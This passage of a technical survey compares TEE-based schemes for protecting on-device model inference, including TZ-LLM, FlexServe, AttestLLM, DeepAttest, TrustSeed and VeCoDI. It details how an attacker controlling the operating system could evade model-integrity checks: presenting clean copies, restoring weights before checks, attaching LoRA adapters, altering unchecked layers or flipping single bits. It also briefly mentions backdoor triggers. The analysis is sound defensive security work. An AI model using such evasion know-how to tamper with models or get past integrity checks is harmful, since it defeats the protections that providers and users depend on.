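TZ-LLM also slows ordinary apps. Moving data out of the way slowed a set of benchmark programs by up to 6.7%, but only during prefill. Wang and colleagues also ran an image classifier and an object detector on the NPU at the same time as a language model. Sharing the NPU across the two worlds slowed these networks by up to 3.8% more than sharing it within Linux. The evaluation includes no energy measurements.

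It is uncertain how well the results carry over to a phone. The board has as much memory as many phones, but it reads from a solid-state drive at about 2 GB per second, and slower storage would lengthen the wait for short prompts. Its NPU also differs from those in phones with Qualcomm processors. Wang and colleagues examined Qualcomm's open-source Linux driver and concluded that they could extract a similarly small driver from it, but they did not build one. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* reports that several programs that run language models on these NPUs depend on Qualcomm's own libraries. Those libraries would add to the trusted code. llama.cpp has its own open-source code for the NPU, which might make it easier to port TZ-LLM. A port would still need the manufacturer's cooperation, because TZ-LLM changes both the TEE kernel and Linux.

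### FlexServe: secure memory without the unbroken stretch

FlexServe, which Wu and colleagues developed at the same institute, avoids moving data. Like TZ-LLM, it runs the model in the secure world, but it keeps the weights in pages scattered across normal memory. A small hypervisor removes those pages from Linux's second-stage table, so Linux can't access them but the secure world still can. Obtaining 8 GB of memory this way took 0.57 seconds instead of 6.44.

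Wang and colleagues had considered and rejected second-stage tables for TZ-LLM, partly because the extra address lookup slows every app while the tables are on. Wu and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.46% and reduced the problem by switching the tables off when nobody has used the model for a while. Code at EL3, the processor's most privileged level, stores a hash of the hypervisor before switching the tables off and checks it when switching them on again, in case Linux has altered the hypervisor in the meantime. Restarting the protection takes about 3 milliseconds. The pages are unprotected while the tables are off, so any weights in them have to be wiped first and loaded again for the next prompt.

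Wu and colleagues compared FlexServe with a system they built to be similar to TZ-LLM, rather than with TZ-LLM itself. Their system overlaps loading with computing, uses the NPU and obtains its memory in one contiguous block. FlexServe produced the first token 1.85 times as fast on average when neither system had weights in memory beforehand. The advantage almost disappeared when no other program was using much memory, since Linux then had little to move. FlexServe's approach looks better for a phone whose memory is usually half full, but it requires trusting a hypervisor as well as the secure world.

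### Does TZ-LLM protect integrity?

Wang and colleagues treat tampering mainly as a way to steal the weights, or intermediate results that would help steal them. In an Iago attack, for example, a hostile operating system gives a trusted program false responses to trick it into revealing secrets. Many defences against such tampering also protect the model's output.

Once the weights are in the secure region, Linux cannot change them, the inference code or the intermediate results. Linux still decides when the model's NPU jobs run, so it could try to repeat a job, start one that the inference code never requested or run jobs in the wrong order. To prevent this, the TEE driver numbers the jobs as it submits them and starts a job only if its number is next. It also checks that the inference code has prepared the job and that the job has not run before. Similarly, Linux schedules the model's threads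 on the main processor, but the TEE controls the locks that make one thread wait for another.

TZ-LLM also avoids a weakness of ASGARD, where Android delivers the NPU's interrupts and can fake one. While the NPU is running a protected job, its interrupts go straight to the TEE. The TEE checks which job runs but does not check that the NPU's arithmetic is right. Linux still controls the NPU's frequency, and Wang and colleagues do not discuss whether a harmful setting could make the NPU miscalculate.

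The paper does not establish that the stored, encrypted model is authenticated. Linux supplies the encrypted file, and Wang and colleagues state that the TEE uses checksums to detect forged content. They do not state whether the checksums depend on a secret key or are signed, or where the TEE keeps the expected values. An ordinary checksum would not stop an attacker who can also replace the expected value.

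The timing of the check is also an open question. Linux loads the weights and can write to each block until the TEE extends the secure region to cover it. If the TEE verified a block before then, Linux could still change it afterwards. A safe design would extend the region first and then verify a message authentication code, or a hash that the model's provider has signed. This would probably add a delay similar to the 0.9 seconds for decryption, though the TEE could overlap some of the verification with computation.

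Only the TEE can recover the key, so an attacker cannot encrypt their own model with it. But encryption alone does not rule out altered or outdated weights. Wang and colleagues describe no version counter, so if a provider kept the same key for an update, Linux could restore the earlier model. They also do not say whether the checksums cover the inference program's saved state, which Linux also stores.

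The prompt and the answer pass through an ordinary app, where Linux can change both. If the model operates other apps, as in the DroidTask tests, a changed answer could cause a different action on the phone.

FlexServe, by Wu and colleagues, goes further and makes integrity a stated goal. After each answer, the TEE signs hashes of the request and response. A remote device that knows the original prompt can use this proof to detect a change to either. The proof is less useful to an app on the same phone, because a hostile kernel can alter the app to skip the check. The paper describes how FlexServe decrypts the stored weights but not how it authenticates them, so the TEE could sign an answer from an altered model.

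### Attacks outside TZ-LLM's scope

Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the secrecy of memory, such as cooling the memory chips and reading the weights from them after switching off the device. They do not discuss physical attacks that change memory, which would matter more for integrity.

They also exclude attacks on the encryption itself and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing. TZ-LLM creates two side channels of its own. The size of each block of weights is visible to Linux when the secure region grows, and the duration of each NPU job is visible when Linux schedules the shadow jobs. Neither exposes the weights, but together they may reveal the model's structure, as the timing of interrupts can in ASGARD. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding the sizes and durations with dummy loading and dummy computation, which would take extra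 time.

Denial of service is out of scope too. Linux supplies the memory, the model file, and time on the processor and NPU, so it can stop the model by withholding any of these.

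## AttestLLM: checking a language model while it runs outside the TEE

TZ-LLM needs gigabytes of secure memory because the whole model runs inside the TEE. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model in the REE and uses the TEE only to check it. At regular intervals, a protected virtual machine with 512 MB of memory copies in a few randomly chosen layers and checks them for a hidden mark. If the mark is wrong, the model has to stop.

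The attacker is the device's owner or a reseller who wants to run a different model in place of the manufacturer's. AttestLLM therefore protects integrity for the manufacturer rather than the user. It does little to keep the weights secret, because they stay in the REE's memory, hidden only by a shuffled layout.

### DeepAttest: a mark in the weights

*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) had used the same approach for image classifiers, so that a device would run only networks its manufacturer had authorised. The manufacturer hides a watermark in layers that make up 10% to 13% of the network. The watermark is a pattern that only the holder of a secret key can read.

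For a convolutional layer, DeepAttest averages the weights over the layer's output channels, which gives a shorter list of numbers *w*. A secret matrix *X* turns this list into another one, *Xw*. The manufacturer then retrains the network until *Xw* is close to a pattern *f* that belongs to one particular device. The retraining minimises

*L = L₀ + γ · MSE(f − Xw)*

where *L₀* is the network's ordinary error, MSE is the mean squared difference, and *γ* sets how much weight the mark gets. Many different sets of weights give a large network about the same accuracy, so there is room for a mark. VGG16's accuracy changed from 91.20% to 91.23%, and MobileNet's from 85.83% to 85.75%.

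On the device, the TEE copies in the marked layers, extracts the pattern and compares it with a stored one. A single wrong bit stops the network. The TEE checks when the network starts, when the operating system reports a change to the memory pages that hold the weights, and whenever a secure timer runs out. Chen and colleagues consider operating systems that can lock those pages, ones that can only report changes to them, and ones that may be corrupt. If the system is corrupt, only the timer triggers checks during a run.

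With a check every 100 images, DeepAttest added 7.2% to the running time and 4.1% to the energy use on a desktop processor with Intel SGX. On a GPU, it added 4.4% to the running time and 1.2% to the energy use, but these figures come from a simulation because no GPU with a TEE was available.

DeepAttest's weakness is that it leaves a large share of the weights unmarked. In *TrustSeed*, Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) object that it can confirm who owns a model but not that the model is intact. To compensate, DeepAttest stores the weights in shuffled order, so an attacker who overwrites memory blindly will probably hit a marked block. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with 10% of the weights marked, an attacker who overwrites more than 4% of the memory escapes detection at most 10% of the time. That calculation doesn't cover an attacker who changes only a handful of weights. Even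 the marked layers are not safe from a careful attacker, because the mark depends only on averages. Raising one weight and lowering its counterpart in another output channel by the same amount leaves *w* unchanged.

### Marking a language model

AttestLLM puts the mark in the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Each layer (the paper calls them transformer blocks) is meant to carry its own part of the mark, so the TEE can check one layer without running the rest of the model. The manufacturer prepares the model on a server:

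1. It runs a secret set of trigger texts through the model and records the activations. Layers with high peak activations tend to matter more for the output, so they get fewer bits of the mark.
2. Within each layer, it selects 40% of the activation channels to carry the mark, with a preference for channels with small values.
3. It trains each layer together with a secret matrix, until the matrix turns the layer's activations into the assigned bits.
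4. It quantizes the model to 8 or 4 bits per weight and repairs the bits of the mark that the rounding has damaged.

Let *Wᵢ* be the original weights of layer *i* and *W′ᵢ* the marked ones. If *Aᵢ* stands for the layer's activations on the trigger texts, *Pᵢ* for the secret matrix and *Bᵢ* for the assigned bits, the training in step 3 minimises

*L = ‖PᵢAᵢ − Bᵢ‖ + α‖W′ᵢ − Wᵢ‖²*

The first term shrinks as the extracted bits approach the assigned ones. The second penalises large changes to the weights, which protects the quality of the text. Zhang and colleagues set *α* to 0.001.

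Step 4 needs another method, because quantized weights move only in fixed steps and ordinary gradients do not work on them. The software selects 100 weights, shifts them a distance *μ* in a random direction *u*, and measures the error *L₊*. It then shifts them the same distance the other way and measures *L₋*. From the two errors it estimates the slope,

*g = (L₊ − L₋) / 2μ · u*

and moves the weights a little against it. It does this 40 times.

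### The check on the device

The protected virtual machine runs under pKVM, as in ASGARD, but the language model stays outside. After secure boot has verified the hypervisor, the virtual machine asks for a first check of the model. Further checks follow after every 100 tokens by default. Zhang and colleagues suggest every 50 tokens for sensitive uses and every 200 to 500 for ordinary conversation. A check works as follows:

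1. The system selects *k* of the model's *M* layers at random.
2. The REE places those layers in a read-only memory region that the virtual machine can see, and the virtual machine copies them into its private memory.
3. The virtual machine decrypts the trigger texts and runs each copied layer. It uses stored activations as the layer's input, so it does not have to compute the earlier layers, and it can process several layers in parallel.
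4. It extracts the bits with the secret matrix and compares them with the assigned ones. At the first mismatch it abandons the check.
5. If every bit matches, the model continues. Otherwise the virtual machine raises an alert or may reset the device.

Both papers call this procedure attestation, but it differs from remote attestation, which the internet standards body IETF describes in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. In remote attestation, a device produces evidence about itself, a verifier evaluates the evidence, and another party, such as a bank, uses the result to decide whether to deal with the device. In AttestLLM, the TEE checks a model on the same device and acts on the result itself, so the procedure works without a connection. But the design includes no signed statement for the manufacturer, so the manufacturer cannot tell remotely whether a phone is still making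 the checks.

### Effects on quality, speed and energy

Zhang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 billion weights: three sizes of Llama 3, two of Qwen3, and Phi-4. They measured text quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and by accuracy on four standard language benchmarks.

The marks barely reduced the models' quality. With 4-bit weights, perplexity rose by 0.62% on average and accuracy fell from 66.37% to 66.30%. With 8-bit weights, the paper reports that the two measures worsened by 0.07% and 0.15%, but its results for the individual models average to tiny improvements. The TEE extracted every bit correctly from all the marked models.

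The speed tests used a device with an eight-core Arm processor, 16 GB of memory and Android 13. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues cut each model into pieces that fit into secure memory and ran every piece inside the TEE, one after another. The table gives the average increase in time per token over the unprotected model, with a check every 100 tokens.

| | AttestLLM, 4-bit | AttestLLM, 8-bit | All pieces in the TEE, 4-bit | All pieces in the TEE, 8-bit |
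| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | +19.6% | +16.8% | +484.3% | +632.7% |
| Energy | +14.5% | +13.7% | +192.5% | +248.9% |

An increase of 19.6% means that one check takes about as long as generating 20 tokens. Most of that time goes into the matrix multiplications that extract the mark. Copying the layers and decrypting the trigger texts take about a tenth of it. Overlapping the copying with the computation reduced the added time from 17.8% to 13.9% for the smaller Qwen3 model with 8-bit weights.

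The comparison makes running a model in the TEE look slower than it has to be. TZ-LLM, by Wang and colleagues, uses the NPU and generated tokens almost as fast as an unprotected model, though loading delayed the first token. AttestLLM's advantage over TZ-LLM is in memory use. AttestLLM takes 512 MB away from Android for a model of any size, whereas TZ-LLM takes about 8 GB for Llama-3-8B while that model runs.

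### The chance of missing a changed layer

Checking a few layers at a time saves work, but a changed layer can escape by luck. Suppose an attacker has changed *t* of a model's *M* layers and the TEE selects *k* for a check. There are C(*M*, *k*) possible selections, all equally likely, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Of these, C(*M* − *t*, *k*) contain only unchanged layers. The chance of escaping one check is the ratio of the two numbers. If the TEE makes a fresh selection each time, the chance of escaping *r* checks is

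*P = [C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]ʳ*

The Qwen3 models have 36 layers, and the TEE checks four at a time. A 1,000-token answer leads to ten checks. With four changed layers, the chance that one check misses them all is 35,960 / 58,905, or 0.61, and the chance that all ten checks do is 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.007.

Zhang and colleagues apply the formula to an attacker who changes two layers. For 1,000 tokens, they calculate that the attacker's chance of escaping detection ranges from 3.7% for Phi-4, with six of 40 layers checked, to 22% for the middle Llama 3 model, with two of 28 checked. They add that the 22% chance falls to less than one in a million over ten such conversations.

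They do not work out the case of a single changed layer, which is the best one for an attacker. The following figures come from putting other values of *t* into their formula, with *M* = 36 and *k* = 4:

| Changed layers | Chance of escaping one check | Chance of escaping ten checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |

A single changed layer has a (36 − *k*)/36 chance of escaping a check of *k* layers, so its chance of escaping ten checks with *k* = 4 is (32/36)¹⁰ ≈ 0.31. Reducing that chance below 1% requires *k* = 14, since (22/36)¹⁰ ≈ 0.007, while *k* = 13 still gives 0.011. If the added time grows in proportion to the number of layers checked, the 13.9% for the smaller Qwen3 model would become almost 50%.

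Detection becomes nearly certain over more conversations, but it does not undo what the altered model has already done. If each check covers four of the 36 layers, the TEE first copies a given layer at the ninth check on average, after about 900 tokens. A model that operates apps on a phone could carry out many harmful actions in that time.

### Changes that leave the mark intact

The formula assumes that a changed layer always fails the check when the TEE copies it, but the tests give little support for this. To test a full replacement, Zhang and colleagues swapped in a version of Llama 3 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, another language model. It matched 78.47% of the bits and failed because AttestLLM requires all of them. However, this model had never carried the mark, and it still matched more than the 50% expected from random guessing. An attacker who slightly alters the marked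 model would presumably keep many more bits. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a partial change and relied only on the formula.

Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the mark is quite tolerant. When Zhang and colleagues added it before quantization and skipped the repair afterwards, 97.19% of the bits survived, although quantization rounds weights throughout the model. (They give the model as a 4-bit Llama 3 1B, but the perplexities in this experiment fit the 8-bit version better, in which case the rounding was milder.)

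Another difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues set the mark's length to 20 bits in total across all layers. In a Qwen3 model with 36 layers, at least 16 layers would have no bits, and an attacker could change those freely. An altered layer with one bit would pass the check by chance about half the time, and because the trigger texts stay the same, it would then pass every later check too. Twenty bits in each layer would fit the rest of the design much better, but the paper does not state this.

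Some of the model's weights are also outside the layers that the TEE samples. Llama 3 8B has a table that converts each of its 128,256 possible tokens into a list of 4,096 numbers, which takes about 525 million weights, or more than 6% of the model. After the last layer, a final step converts activations back into tokens. Swapping the weights for "yes" and "no" in this step would swap the two words in every answer, and the TEE would not detect it whichever layers it sampled.

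An attacker can also leave the existing weights alone and add new ones. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model's intermediate results, usually to adapt it to a new task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to the REE could attach one, and they propose two defences. Memory-layout randomization keeps moving code and data around, so the attacker has trouble finding the right place to attach the adapter. Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its code, which could reveal an adapter that needs extra steps. The paper first describes these as separate techniques that a developer could combine with AttestLLM, and later as part of its protocol. It reports no measurements of either defence.

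### A keyed hash instead of a watermark

The TEE already has an exact copy of each selected layer, so it could simply compute a message authentication code (MAC). This is the usual method in remote attestation. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, give the standard form,

*H = MAC(K, challenge ‖ memory)*

where *K* is a secret key, the challenge is a fresh value from the verifier, and ‖ means that one follows the other. For a check within one phone, the TEE could store a tag for each layer when it installs the model and recompute the tag from the copy.

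A MAC would settle most of the doubts about tolerance. Changing one bit anywhere in a layer changes the tag, and the TEE could also store tags for the token table and the final step. The manufacturer would not have to retrain the model. A MAC check would probably also be faster, since extracting the mark is the slow part of AttestLLM's check. On Wang and colleagues' board, decrypting 8 GB of weights took 0.89 seconds. At a similar speed, computing tags for four of 32 layers would take about 0.1 seconds.

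A watermark has advantages against theft. It can survive small changes, so a manufacturer can still recognise a stolen model after somebody has modified it. DeepAttest also gives each device its own code, which could reveal where a leaked copy came from. But tolerance of small changes is a defect for detecting manipulation, because a small change can ruin a model. Alsharkawy and colleagues flipped one carefully chosen bit in GPT-2 Medium, an older language model, and its perplexity rose from 37.70 to 7.32 × 10⁴⁴. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compare their watermark with a MAC.

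Because such small changes can do so much harm, Alsharkawy and colleagues argue that hashing randomly selected parts of the model is not enough either, and that hashing the whole model is too slow. In their system, TrustSeed, a remote verifier sends the device a random token and a secret seed. The TEE uses the seed to temporarily change the weights, the device runs the model once on the token, and the TEE returns a signed hash of the last activations and the output. The verifier does the same with its own copy of the model and compares the hashes. The temporary changes prevent an attacker from computing the right hash in advance.

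On two small Nvidia computers for edge devices, hashing a full model took 7 to 30 times as long as TrustSeed. TrustSeed detected all the backdoors and targeted bit flips in the tests. But when Alsharkawy and colleagues flipped the top bit of a randomly chosen weight, TrustSeed detected the change only about 70% of the time, whereas a full hash would always detect it. Simple checksums, developed mainly to detect bit flips, are another way to avoid the time a full hash takes.

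### A clean copy for the checker

A MAC would not help if the TEE checked one copy of the model while the phone ran another. A compromised device can present a saved copy of the correct code while executing something else, and *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes such attacks as among the most common in remote attestation. The usual countermeasure, a fresh random number in each request, stops a device from replaying an old answer, but a device that still has the genuine data can compute a new one.

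AttestLLM is especially exposed to this. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker with access to everything on the device except the TEE, but the REE supplies the layers selected for checking. An attacker who controls Android can keep the original model file in flash storage, run an altered model, and supply the genuine layers whenever the virtual machine asks for them. Selecting layers at random does not prevent this, because the REE has to learn which layers to supply. In practice, the design relies on the operating system being uncompromised, although its threat model does not clearly rule out an attacker who controls it.

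Using a protected virtual machine adds to the problem because a virtual machine under pKVM can access only its own pages and those that Android shares with it, while TrustZone's secure world can read normal memory directly. Direct access would not fully solve the problem, because the TEE would still need to determine which of several copies the inference program was using.

Zhang and colleagues again rely on memory-layout randomization and control-flow attestation, which they say ensure that the model in the REE is the one the TEE has checked. Randomization may hinder an attacker who has to search memory blindly, but it does little against one who controls the kernel, because the inference program must find its weights and the kernel can observe where it reads them. Control-flow attestation checks the path a program takes, but Alsharkawy and colleagues point out that changing a model's weights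 leaves this path unchanged. The path may also stay the same if the program reads altered weights from a different address.

TrustSeed has a similar gap. It assumes that an attacker who recreates the temporary changes on a clean copy would take too long to answer. But if Android can direct the TEE to a clean copy, the TEE makes the changes there itself and the attacker loses no time.

### Changes between checks

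An attacker can also use a single copy and restore it before each check. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues give the example of electricity meters that report false readings all month and reload the correct program just before a scheduled check. A random schedule doesn't necessarily prevent this, since malicious software can erase itself when it detects an incoming request. In AttestLLM, the REE generates the tokens and supplies the layers, so it can detect each check in advance. The sampling formula no longer applies, because it assumes that changed layers stay changed.

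DeepAttest's page monitoring addresses this gap, but it relies on reports from the operating system. If the operating system is compromised, DeepAttest falls back on the secure timer, which again leaves an interval between checks. Even a timer would be unreliable under pKVM, because a malicious Android kernel can prevent a protected virtual machine from running, as the Android Open Source Project acknowledges. A virtual machine that is not running cannot start a check or reset the device after a failed one. The kernel could let the first check pass and then suspend the virtual machine while the model continues to run.

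For microcontrollers, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues close the gap with a small piece of extra hardware. It records when program memory last changed. Software cannot alter this record, and the MAC covers it, so a verifier learns both the program's present state and how long it has been in that state. If nothing has changed, the device can skip measuring the whole memory again, so most checks take the same short time regardless of the program's size. The method relies on these chips running programs directly from one fixed memory, whereas a phone can hold a model anywhere in its memory, in several copies.

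A phone's hypervisor could instead prevent changes to the model. It could verify the whole model once, then make the model's pages read-only for Android in the second-stage page table and use the IOMMUs to block writes from other hardware. Those pages would then need no periodic checks. To stop Android from switching to another copy of the model, the hypervisor would also have to protect the inference code and the addresses it uses, much as SecDeep's checker did when it took control of Linux's page tables.

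## VeCoDI: verifiable inference on low-end edge devices

Small embedded devices can't use a hypervisor to make a model's memory read-only, because their processors lack the memory management unit this requires. *VeCoDI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) instead protects the model by stopping all other software while the model runs. The TEE then signs the result, so a remote party can verify that a particular device ran a particular model from start to finish.

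### Microcontrollers and TrustZone-M

A microcontroller combines a processor, flash storage and working memory on one cheap chip. Kiri and colleagues used a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q test board, whose chip has one Arm Cortex-M33 core running at 110 MHz, 512 KB of flash and 256 KB of working memory. A phone with 16 GB of working memory has about 65,000 times as much. Most microcontrollers have no NPU, so the core does all the arithmetic.

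Many microcontrollers run a small real-time operating system instead of Android or Linux. FreeRTOS is widely used, and Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon (2026) point out in *SMARM+* that all tasks in its standard version have the same privileges. An attacker who takes over one task can therefore change the memory of every other task, including a model's weights. Attackers can also often get physical access to the device and read its flash. The model's output may control a machine directly, for instance when a network that detects pedestrians triggers a brake.

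Many defences are too demanding for these chips. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a survey in which Huckelberry and colleagues judged that obfuscation and even TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, were infeasible on them but that secure boot was practical.

TrustZone-M, Arm's version of TrustZone for microcontrollers, also has a secure and a normal world but no secure monitor to switch between them. The processor is in the secure world whenever it executes code from secure memory. Normal code can enter that memory only at fixed entry points, so it cannot jump into the middle of a function and skip a check. Secure software sets which addresses are secure by programming the Security Attribution Unit (SAU), and can change these settings at any time.

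The normal and secure worlds share one core and its interrupts. Normal-world software can interrupt secure code, but secure code can turn off all interrupts so that no other program runs until it finishes. The isolation between the worlds depends on correct settings. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon cite practical attacks on devices whose developers had assigned peripherals to the wrong world or stored keys badly.

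### SecureQNN: the last layers in the secure world

A whole network can take up most of a microcontroller's memory. On the same type of board, Costa, Gomes and colleagues (2023) found in *SecureQNN* that running an image classifier entirely in the secure world took 55.5% of working memory, and running a network that detects people took 69.4%. As on phones, normal programs cannot use that memory even when the network is idle.

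SecureQNN therefore puts only the last layers in the secure world, as DarkneTZ does on phones. Its software decides how many by simulating a thief who copies the unprotected layers and trains replacements for the rest. It protects more layers until the thief needs at least as many rounds of training as the owner needed for the whole network. In 2023 this software was still in development, and Costa and colleagues published measurements only for networks that ran entirely in the secure world.

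SecureQNN is meant to prevent theft. Costa and colleagues assume an attacker who reads everything in the normal world but otherwise follows the protocol. Secure boot would detect altered firmware at the next start, and the update service refuses older versions. But while the device is running, SecureQNN leaves the early layers, the image and the final label as open to changes as DarkneTZ does.

### An isolated region in normal memory

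SecureQNN also puts inference code in the secure world, next to the device's keys, where a flaw in that code could expose them. VeCoDI keeps the code and the model in normal memory and uses the secure world only to guard them. Kiri and colleagues call the guarded region Shangri-La. The secure world manages it in four stages:

1. **Provision.** In a trusted setting such as a factory, the model's provider installs the inference code and the weights in normal flash. The provider can encrypt some or all of the weights. The secure world stores the decryption key and a hash that identifies the code and the model.
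2. **Create.** When normal software asks for the region, the secure world recomputes the hash and refuses if it has changed. Otherwise, it marks the code and the unencrypted weights as secure memory, which shuts normal software out. It decrypts the remaining weights into working memory that it has also marked as secure.
3. **Execute.** The secure world turns off interrupts, marks the region as normal memory and starts the inference code. When the code finishes, the secure world erases its temporary data, marks the region as secure again and turns interrupts back on.
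4. **Destroy.** The secure world wipes the decrypted weights and returns the memory to normal software.

Marking the region as normal just before the run keeps the inference code away from the device's secrets. If the code ran from secure memory, the processor would be in the secure world, and a bug in the code could expose the keys. With only one core and no interrupts, no other program can access the region while it is open.

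The hash covers both the encrypted and the plain weights, so altered weights in any layer should fail the check, even in layers that the provider does not mind publishing.

In VeCoDI's published pseudocode for Create, the secure world computes the hash before it marks the memory as secure, and it turns off interrupts only later, in Execute. Normal software might therefore interrupt Create after the hash is computed and change the code before the memory is secured. Marking the memory first would prevent this.

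The other detail is that turning off interrupts stops other programs, but a peripheral can continue a direct memory access transfer it has already begun, and the region counts as normal memory during the run. Kiri and colleagues assume a controller that can restrict such transfers, and their board has one, but the steps for Execute do not use it to keep other transfers out.

A reset during a run could also leave decrypted weights in normal memory. Kiri and colleagues propose wiping that memory at start-up.

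### From a camera image to a verified result

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a distant camera sees a person. The provider has already registered the operator's public key on the device and set a limit on the number of inferences.

1. The operator signs a request that contains the model's identifier, any public settings and a counter one higher than for the last inference.
2. Normal software on the device passes the request to the secure world, which checks the signature, the counter and the limit.
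3. The secure world starts the inference code in the isolated region. The code reads the image directly from the camera's connection and immediately runs the network on it.
4. The secure world signs the result with a key that never leaves it:

*proof = Sign(device key; code, counter, model identifier, settings, result, provider's public key)*

5. Normal software sends the result and the proof to the operator, who passes them to a verifier. The operator can also act as the verifier.

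If normal software changes the result from "person" to "nobody", the signature no longer matches. If an attacker reuses an old proof, its counter is out of date. If the attacker runs an older model still registered on the device, the proof contains the wrong model identifier. If the device resets before the code finishes, the secure world signs nothing. The verifier does not need the image, so the proof does not expose what the camera recorded.

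VeCoDI's proof links a result to the run that produced it, whereas remote attestation only identifies the software. The proof relies on the isolation to keep attackers from changing the calculation, rather than testing the arithmetic, as Freivalds' check does.

### The attackers and the trusted code

Kiri and colleagues consider one attacker who wants to steal the model and another who wants the verifier to accept a false result. Both can control the party that requests inferences and all normal software on the device. The thief can also control the verifier and read the flash chip directly. The limit on inferences is meant to stop the thief from reconstructing the model through repeated queries, and it would also hamper a search for adversarial inputs.

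Kiri and colleagues assume that the secure world has no flaws, so neither attacker can break into it. They also exclude denial of service, side channels, invasive changes to the hardware, and fault injection, in which an attacker makes the chip miscalculate by disturbing, for instance, its supply voltage. They acknowledge that physical attacks are powerful against low-end edge devices, so excluding these attacks matters for a device such as a camera on a lamp post.

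VeCoDI adds 1,523 lines of code to the secure world. A version that runs the inference there would need 34,865 lines, mostly for CMSIS-NN, Arm's library of neural-network functions for microcontrollers. The 1,523 lines don't include Trusted Firmware-M, the open-source software that runs the rest of the secure world and creates the signatures.

The reduction protects the device's other secrets more than it protects the model's answer, which still depends on CMSIS-NN and the camera driver working correctly. Kiri and colleagues make the provider responsible for that code and state that VeCoDI cannot guarantee the inference if the code contains a vulnerability. Such a flaw should not, however, endanger the secure world.

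### Time, memory and interrupts

The test network was a small ResNet with 76.4 KB of weights. Kiri and colleagues encrypted the last three layers (38.6 KB), following a 2025 version of SecureQNN. The other 37.8 KB stayed readable in flash, and the network used them directly from there, without a second copy.

Kiri and colleagues gave the secure world 64 KB of working memory, which was too little for the whole network, so they ran the baseline for the speed comparison in normal memory. The limit was partly due to their configuration, since Costa and colleagues had fitted whole networks into the secure world on the same type of board.

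| Operation | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Inference in the baseline | 1,160.93 ms |
| Inference in VeCoDI's isolated region | 1,161.76 ms |
| Signing the proof | 230.38 ms extra |
| Registering a user and a limit | 457.03 ms |
| Creating the region | 76.57 ms |
| Destroying the region | 2.64 ms |

The paper's headline overhead of 0.07% is the difference between the first two rows. The paper excludes the proof, which adds about 20%, on the grounds that any comparable system would have to sign its results. The baseline also checks signed requests, so the comparison does not measure the full overhead over an unprotected network. Creating the region takes longer when more of the model is encrypted, but a device needs to do this only once per session.

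These tests used an image stored in flash. With a real camera, ten inferences took 1,428.42 milliseconds on average, compared with 1,427.57 for the baseline. Kiri and colleagues also tried to read the protected weights, overwrite the code, repeat an old request, exceed the limit and substitute a different model identifier. The board blocked every attempt, though they tested each type of attack only once. They did not measure energy use.

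For a device that controls a machine, disabled interrupts are a bigger problem than the delay. VeCoDI disables interrupts for more than a second, and the processor cannot respond to an emergency stop or adjust a motor during that time.

Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon study the same conflict for memory checks. They build on SMARM, which hashes memory one block at a time in a secret random order and allows interrupts between blocks. Malware can try to escape detection by moving after each block. If it fits into one of *n* blocks, its chance of escaping a full pass is about (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, or 37% for large *n*. Seven passes reduce that chance to less than 0.1%.

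That method checks what is in memory but not what a program computed. For inference, Kiri and colleagues suggest allowing interrupts, making the program and the table of interrupt handlers read-only, and including a hash of the table in the proof. They have not built this version.

### Whether the sensor saw something real

Kiri and colleagues write that a valid proof guarantees an untampered input, but this holds only once the input reaches the chip. An attacker with access to the board could replace the camera with a device that sends stored pictures, and VeCoDI would classify them correctly and sign the results.

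*SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) describes real attacks on this part of the path. In one, researchers manipulated the connection to a fingerprint reader to get past the limit on failed attempts. In another, injected commands changed the operating modes of a drone's sensors. Normal software might likewise leave VeCoDI's camera in a harmful mode before an inference, so the provider's code has to set up the camera itself.

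Noori and Shepherd protect sensor readings with extra hardware. After start-up, a dedicated controller takes over the sensor, encrypts each reading, and adds a message authentication code and a sequence number. A new processor instruction releases the reading only if the code is valid and the number is higher than the last one. On a reprogrammable chip with an accelerometer, a reading took 51.9 microseconds to arrive, and throughput was 5.3% higher than with ordinary software. Estimated power use rose from 118 to 368 milliwatts.

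Even this design trusts the sensor and its wires, and it does not stop an attacker from manipulating what the sensor measures. An attacker can still shake the accelerometer or, in VeCoDI's case, hold a photograph or a backdoor trigger in front of the camera.

VeCoDI's counter also does not show exactly when the camera took the picture. Hostile software could hold back a signed request until a person had left the camera's view. The verifier could limit this by rejecting late answers.

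The proof does not protect a motor on the same board if normal software controls the motor, because that software can ignore the result. The inference code could operate the motor directly from the isolated region, but normal software could override the command after the run ended.

### MichScan: watching the power supply

MichScan (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) detects a changed model from outside the chip, without a TEE or access to the weights. It is designed for customers who license a model and cannot inspect it. It uses the processor's power consumption, which varies slightly with the numbers the processor handles.

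Before deployment, the customer runs the model 500 times on the same input and records the voltage across a resistor in the power supply. A filter removes most of the noise. The customer then uses one recording as the template and compares the other 499 with it to measure how much recordings of the unaltered model vary.

To check the model later, the customer runs the same input a few more times and compares the new similarity values with the old ones. MichScan uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the values together and calculates how likely such a difference would be if the model had not changed. It raises an alarm if that probability is below 1 in 100,000.

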